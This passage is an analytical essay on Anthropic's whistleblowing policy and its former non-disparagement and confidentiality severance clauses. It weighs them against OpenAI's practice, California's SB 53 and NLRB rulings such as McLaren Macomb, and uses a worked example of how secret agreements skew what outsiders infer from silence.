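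In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy on reporting suspected breaches of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first assessment dated 18 December, welcomed this but stressed that the publication was partial. Other misconduct, including most violations of law, came under internal policies that Anthropic had not published. Employees could report anonymously through an outside platform, NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about Kaplan. AIWI could not yet tell how the policy related to the unpublished ones, how far it covered research partners, or on what legal basis Anthropic described internal reports as protected from retaliation.

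AIWI called Anthropic the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems somewhat generous, given the events of July 2024 and that a California law requiring an internal reporting channel was about to take effect. But AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how its system works, which goes beyond publishing a policy.

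Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The Future of Life Institute still scored Anthropic 0 on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, at least one board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Anthropic makes no similar commitment in it for reports about the chief executive, the case that worried a commenter in 2024.

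A good internal channel is useful, but it does not replace the freedom to speak outside the company. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and runs a large whistleblower program. In 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented, the person had first reported the problem internally. The figure shows that people who use the approved channel often face retaliation. It does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, since most whistleblowers start inside their company anyway (75% in the successful cases of 2021).

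### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it protects covered employees from retaliation for telling the authorities that a developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern.

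Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, but its record on whistleblower protections is a bit mixed. According to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, Anthropic criticized the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in its letter backing that bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Transformer notes that SB 53 defines "employees" more narrowly than SB 1047 did and sets a higher threshold for the information people are protected in disclosing.

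SB 53 would therefore do little for the former employee in the table. It would protect a covered employee who told the authorities about a rushed safety test if the test concealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protections the institute describes would not cover the same complaint in a newspaper. They also would not cover complaints about incompetent managers or harmful lobbying, unless those complaints revealed such a danger or a breach of the law. Whether a former employee can make those criticisms publicly still depends mainly on what they signed and whether Anthropic has released them from it.

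## How serious the practice was

Some people in the LessWrong discussion thought Anthropic deserved much gentler treatment than OpenAI. Anthropic had offered departing staff extra money, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away money they had already earned. Anthropic's terms resembled those of many startups, it said it had begun removing them before Habryka wrote anything, and they probably applied to few people. Most of this is true or at least plausible, but it excuses the promise not to criticize the company much better than the secrecy.

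### Extra pay and earned pay

One commenter, who had collected severance templates for their own startup, thought the stakes were far lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because someone who refused to sign would probably lose only a few weeks' or months' salary. Another, listing what made OpenAI's conduct so bad, said that withholding wages from someone who refuses to sign might even be a crime in California, though whether equity counts as wages is a complicated legal question.

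That commenter also asked whether a company lets people get legal advice before they sign. Anthropic looks better than OpenAI here too, at least in the one case with public details, where it paid for Nanda's lawyer. OpenAI gave at least two people only seven days to sign.

Anthropic probably treated its departing staff better than OpenAI did. But Habryka was mainly worried about everyone else, and he thought Anthropic's agreements harmed public discussion about as much as OpenAI's. A job applicant or legislator who notices that nobody from a company criticizes it needs to know whether the silence means anything, and how the company obtained it matters much less to them.

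### What silence tells an outsider

An example with invented numbers shows how much non-disparagement agreements could reduce public criticism. Suppose 200 people leave an AI company and 60 of them (30%) have serious concerns about it. If they are free to speak, 36 of those 60 (60%) voice their concerns publicly. If all 200 have signed non-disparagement agreements, only 3 of the 60 (5%) do. The other 140 say nothing critical in either case.

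When everyone is free, 36 people speak. The other 24 with concerns stay silent, as do the 140 without, so 24 of the 164 silent people have concerns, or about 15%. Silence is therefore fairly reassuring, because it halves the estimate for any given person. When everyone has signed, only 3 speak, and 57 of the 197 silent people have concerns, or about 29%. Silence now tells an outsider almost nothing. (In the notation of Bayes' rule, the two results are 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) and 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7).)

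An outsider who knows about the agreements can use the second figure, which leaves them with less information but doesn't mislead them. An outsider who doesn't know will use the first figure and believe that a silent former employee is half as likely to have concerns as they really are. The error is even larger if the outsider estimates the number of worried people from the number of critics. If there are three critics and the outsider assumes that 60% of worried people speak, they will conclude that five people were worried, when 60 were.

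This is why the secrecy was worse than the promise not to criticize. One participant in the discussion called the secrecy "much more insidious" and wanted any account of Anthropic's practice to mention it.

The money still makes some difference to public discussion, because it affects how many people sign. Suppose half of the people with concerns would turn down severance pay, but only a tenth would give up vested equity. Then about 22% of the people who stayed silent would have concerns at the company offering severance, and 28% at the company threatening equity. People who refuse can often tell others about the offer, so a weak incentive also makes the secret harder to keep. "Similarly bad" therefore overstates it a little. But Nanda, who had a lawyer and no equity at stake, still signed without seriously considering a refusal, so a modest payment may be enough to get most people to sign.

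### The defence that everyone does it

The commenter with the templates had one from a leading investor's human resources department and one from a leading Silicon Valley law firm. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement confidential, as did the top three Google results for a severance template. The commenter also asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which estimated that 70–80% of startups would have a non-disparagement clause and 80–90% a confidentiality clause. Those percentages are guesses, but the templates are decent evidence that a lawyer asked for a routine severance letter would have included both clauses without prompting.

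A co-founder of Wave, a mobile-money company, gave a similar account of its practice in an earlier LessWrong discussion. Wave paid severance only to people who agreed not to say bad things about it, and the co-founder believed this had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases. He guessed that about three quarters of the larger companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator had similar templates. Habryka was not persuaded, and objected to Wave's practice as he did to Anthropic's. He had recommended Wave to people for years, and felt betrayed to learn that the company had paid to filter what he heard about it.

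The Wave co-founder also passed on advice from Y Combinator's internal forum that the major law firms usually put non-disparagement terms in the severance template, not in the employment agreement, where they would be a red flag. McCandlish admitted that Anthropic had such terms in some employment contracts outside the United States. Customs may differ in other countries, but the people who defended severance clauses as normal gave no reason to think that putting them in employment contracts was normal too.

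Nanda's confidentiality clause was also slightly stricter than the one in the law firm's template. The template covered the "terms and contents" of the agreement, while Nanda's clause covered its existence as well. Neither allowed a signer to disclose a promise not to criticize the company. But under the template, a person could say they had signed a severance agreement, and a listener who knew what these usually contain could guess that it included such a promise.

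Employers have reasons for both clauses, but they could get most of what they want with much less restrictive terms. One commenter, trying to make the best case for such contracts, suggested a version that would let signers disclose that they had been paid not to complain about being fired, and let them criticize the company years later based on public information. The commenter with the templates imagined that a signer could have asked for permission to disclose the non-disparagement clause as "a very minor point of negotiation", but if it was that minor, Anthropic could have included the permission in the template.

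Another participant in the Wave discussion argued that if most companies use these clauses and one drops them, people who don't know this may think worse of that company, because only its former staff complain. In the invented example, the company without the clauses has 36 public critics and the other has 3, although they are equally good. This gives every company a reason to keep the clauses. It is also a good reason to want them disclosed, since outsiders could then allow for them.

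### Did anyone object?

LessWrong user kave suggested weighing the standard-practice defence by how the clauses were introduced and how Anthropic responded to any objections. If a lawyer had put them in a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever pushed back, kave would consider Anthropic's conduct somewhat less bad, although the company should still have caught the mistake. If its leaders had asked for the clause, chosen its form, or kept it when a departing employee wanted it removed, kave would consider that quite bad.

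In a later critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mikhail Samin reported, without naming a source, that Anthropic had refused a request about the clause. If his report is accurate, at least one person at Anthropic considered an objection to the clause and decided to keep it, so the company can't say that nobody raised the problem.

Anthropic's leaders may not have known. At Wave, one former employee got the clause removed from their own agreement, but thought the person they had negotiated with could not change the default and that the founders might never have heard about it. Another noticed the clause and objected, was told to contact someone else, and apparently ran out of time. Samin does not identify who at Anthropic refused or when, so the refusal may have come from a founder, as Kave's worst case requires, or from someone in human resources who was reluctant to depart from the template.

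### What US labor law allowed

By the time Anthropic began its review, the standard clauses had also become legally doubtful in the United States. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, protects the right of private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Its 2023 decision *McLaren Macomb* concerned a hospital that had offered 11 furloughed employees severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or disclosing the terms. The board ruled that merely offering such broad terms was unlawful.

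The NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements* explains that an employer may not make someone choose between receiving benefits and exercising their rights under labor law. An offer of extra pay can therefore be unlawful even if the employer doesn't threaten to withhold anything the person has already earned.

The decision covers employees with or without a union, but not supervisors or managers, according to Akin Gump's *NLRB Rules That Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements* (2023). It therefore leaves out many of the people who would know most about a company's decisions. It also came too late for Nanda, who left in mid-2022 and whose agreement referred to British law. At that time, under two 2020 decisions, the board did not consider offering such terms unlawful by itself.

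The decision also doesn't directly protect warnings about AI. A complaint that low pay is driving people away is about working conditions, but a warning that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon may not be. An employer could respond by exempting all speech that labor law protects and still forbid that warning.

Even so, the ruling weakens the claim that Anthropic was just using acceptable boilerplate. According to McCandlish, the clauses were still in its standard agreements on 1 June 2024, more than 15 months after the decision. If the American version was as broad as Nanda's, and Anthropic offered it to people who were not supervisors, the company probably broke the rule. Anthropic has not published the American wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

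The NLRB later considered a clause much like Nanda's in *Prime Communications, LP* (2026). A Texas phone retailer had paid a departing analyst $5,000 to make no negative remarks about it, "whether true or untrue", and to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement secret. The analyst signed in 2019, but the agreement had no end date, and the judge found that keeping it in force was unlawful too. The retailer said it had already assured the board's regional office in writing that the provisions no longer applied, but the judge did not count this as individual notice to the analyst. The board ordered the company to withdraw the overly broad language and write to every former employee who had signed. McCandlish's comment on a web forum did not promise that Anthropic would contact anyone, so it would fall well short of such an order.

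*McLaren Macomb* may not last much longer. A federal appeals court decided the hospital's case without settling whether the new standard was right, which, according to Fredrikson, left the standard in place as board precedent. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying it, but judges kept following the decision, most recently in a May 2026 case described in Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). Two of the three board members who decided the Prime case in April 2026 were open to reconsidering the precedent, but applied it because they had no three-member majority to overrule it.

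James Macy joined the board in August, adding a third potential vote to overrule *McLaren Macomb*. Nine days later the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, published a list of precedents she wanted overturned. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that she had already asked the board, in *Valley Radiology*, to overrule the severance decision. The enlarged majority reversed its first precedent in late September, but that precedent concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), written that month, advised employers that *McLaren Macomb* remained binding until the board overruled it. A reversal would make non-disparagement clauses easier to use, but the decision was in force while they were still Anthropic's default.

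### The delay

If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic deserves some credit for starting to remove the clauses before Habryka wrote about them, but it did not tell the public until after he had. One commenter argued that Anthropic should have spoken when the OpenAI news broke, not after Habryka had built up pressure for scrutiny.

The commenter with the templates replied that legal changes take time, that Anthropic's problem was much smaller than OpenAI's, and that few people had thought about these clauses until very recently. This is a reasonable defence of a slow rewrite. A company with contracts in several countries needs advice on each of them, and rushing can lead to mistakes like the inconsistent wording in OpenAI's emails.

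This is a poor defence of the silence. Anthropic could have admitted what was in its templates before it finished rewriting them. When McCandlish made the announcement, he said the review was still under way, so he could have written much the same comment in early June. The claim that nobody had been thinking about the issue is also weak, since *McLaren Macomb* had been public for over a year and LessWrong users had already argued about the same combination of clauses at Wave. It can't explain the silence after 17 May, when OpenAI's version became national news.

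The delay mattered because people were asking during those weeks which other AI companies had similar terms, and former employees who had signed concealed agreements with Anthropic were not allowed to say that it did. Anthropic could have answered at any time. It may have intended to do so after finishing its review, but it has published nothing showing this.

### How many people signed

Severance usually goes only to people who are dismissed or laid off, so the number of signers may be small. Anthropic has never published the number, and Nanda is the only signer known by name. Samin's employee may have objected and never signed.

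If few people signed, the effect on public discussion would be much weaker. If only a fifth of the 200 people in the invented example had signed, and concerns were equally common among signers and everyone else, about 18% of the silent people would have concerns, compared with 15% if there were no agreements. An outsider who didn't know about the clause would only slightly underestimate that share.

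But concerns might not be equally common among former employees. Some people who are dismissed have a grudge and little of substance to report. Others may have lost their jobs partly because they kept objecting to something, and outsiders would most want to hear from them. A clause that reaches only dismissed staff could silence few people and still suppress much of the relevant criticism. The clauses in employment contracts outside the United States could also bind people who resigned or still worked at the company.

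Publishing the number of people who signed would settle some of this. If only two or three had signed, an exact figure might help others identify them, which is a fair reason not to give one. Anthropic could still have said "fewer than ten", or given the share of departing employees it had asked to sign.
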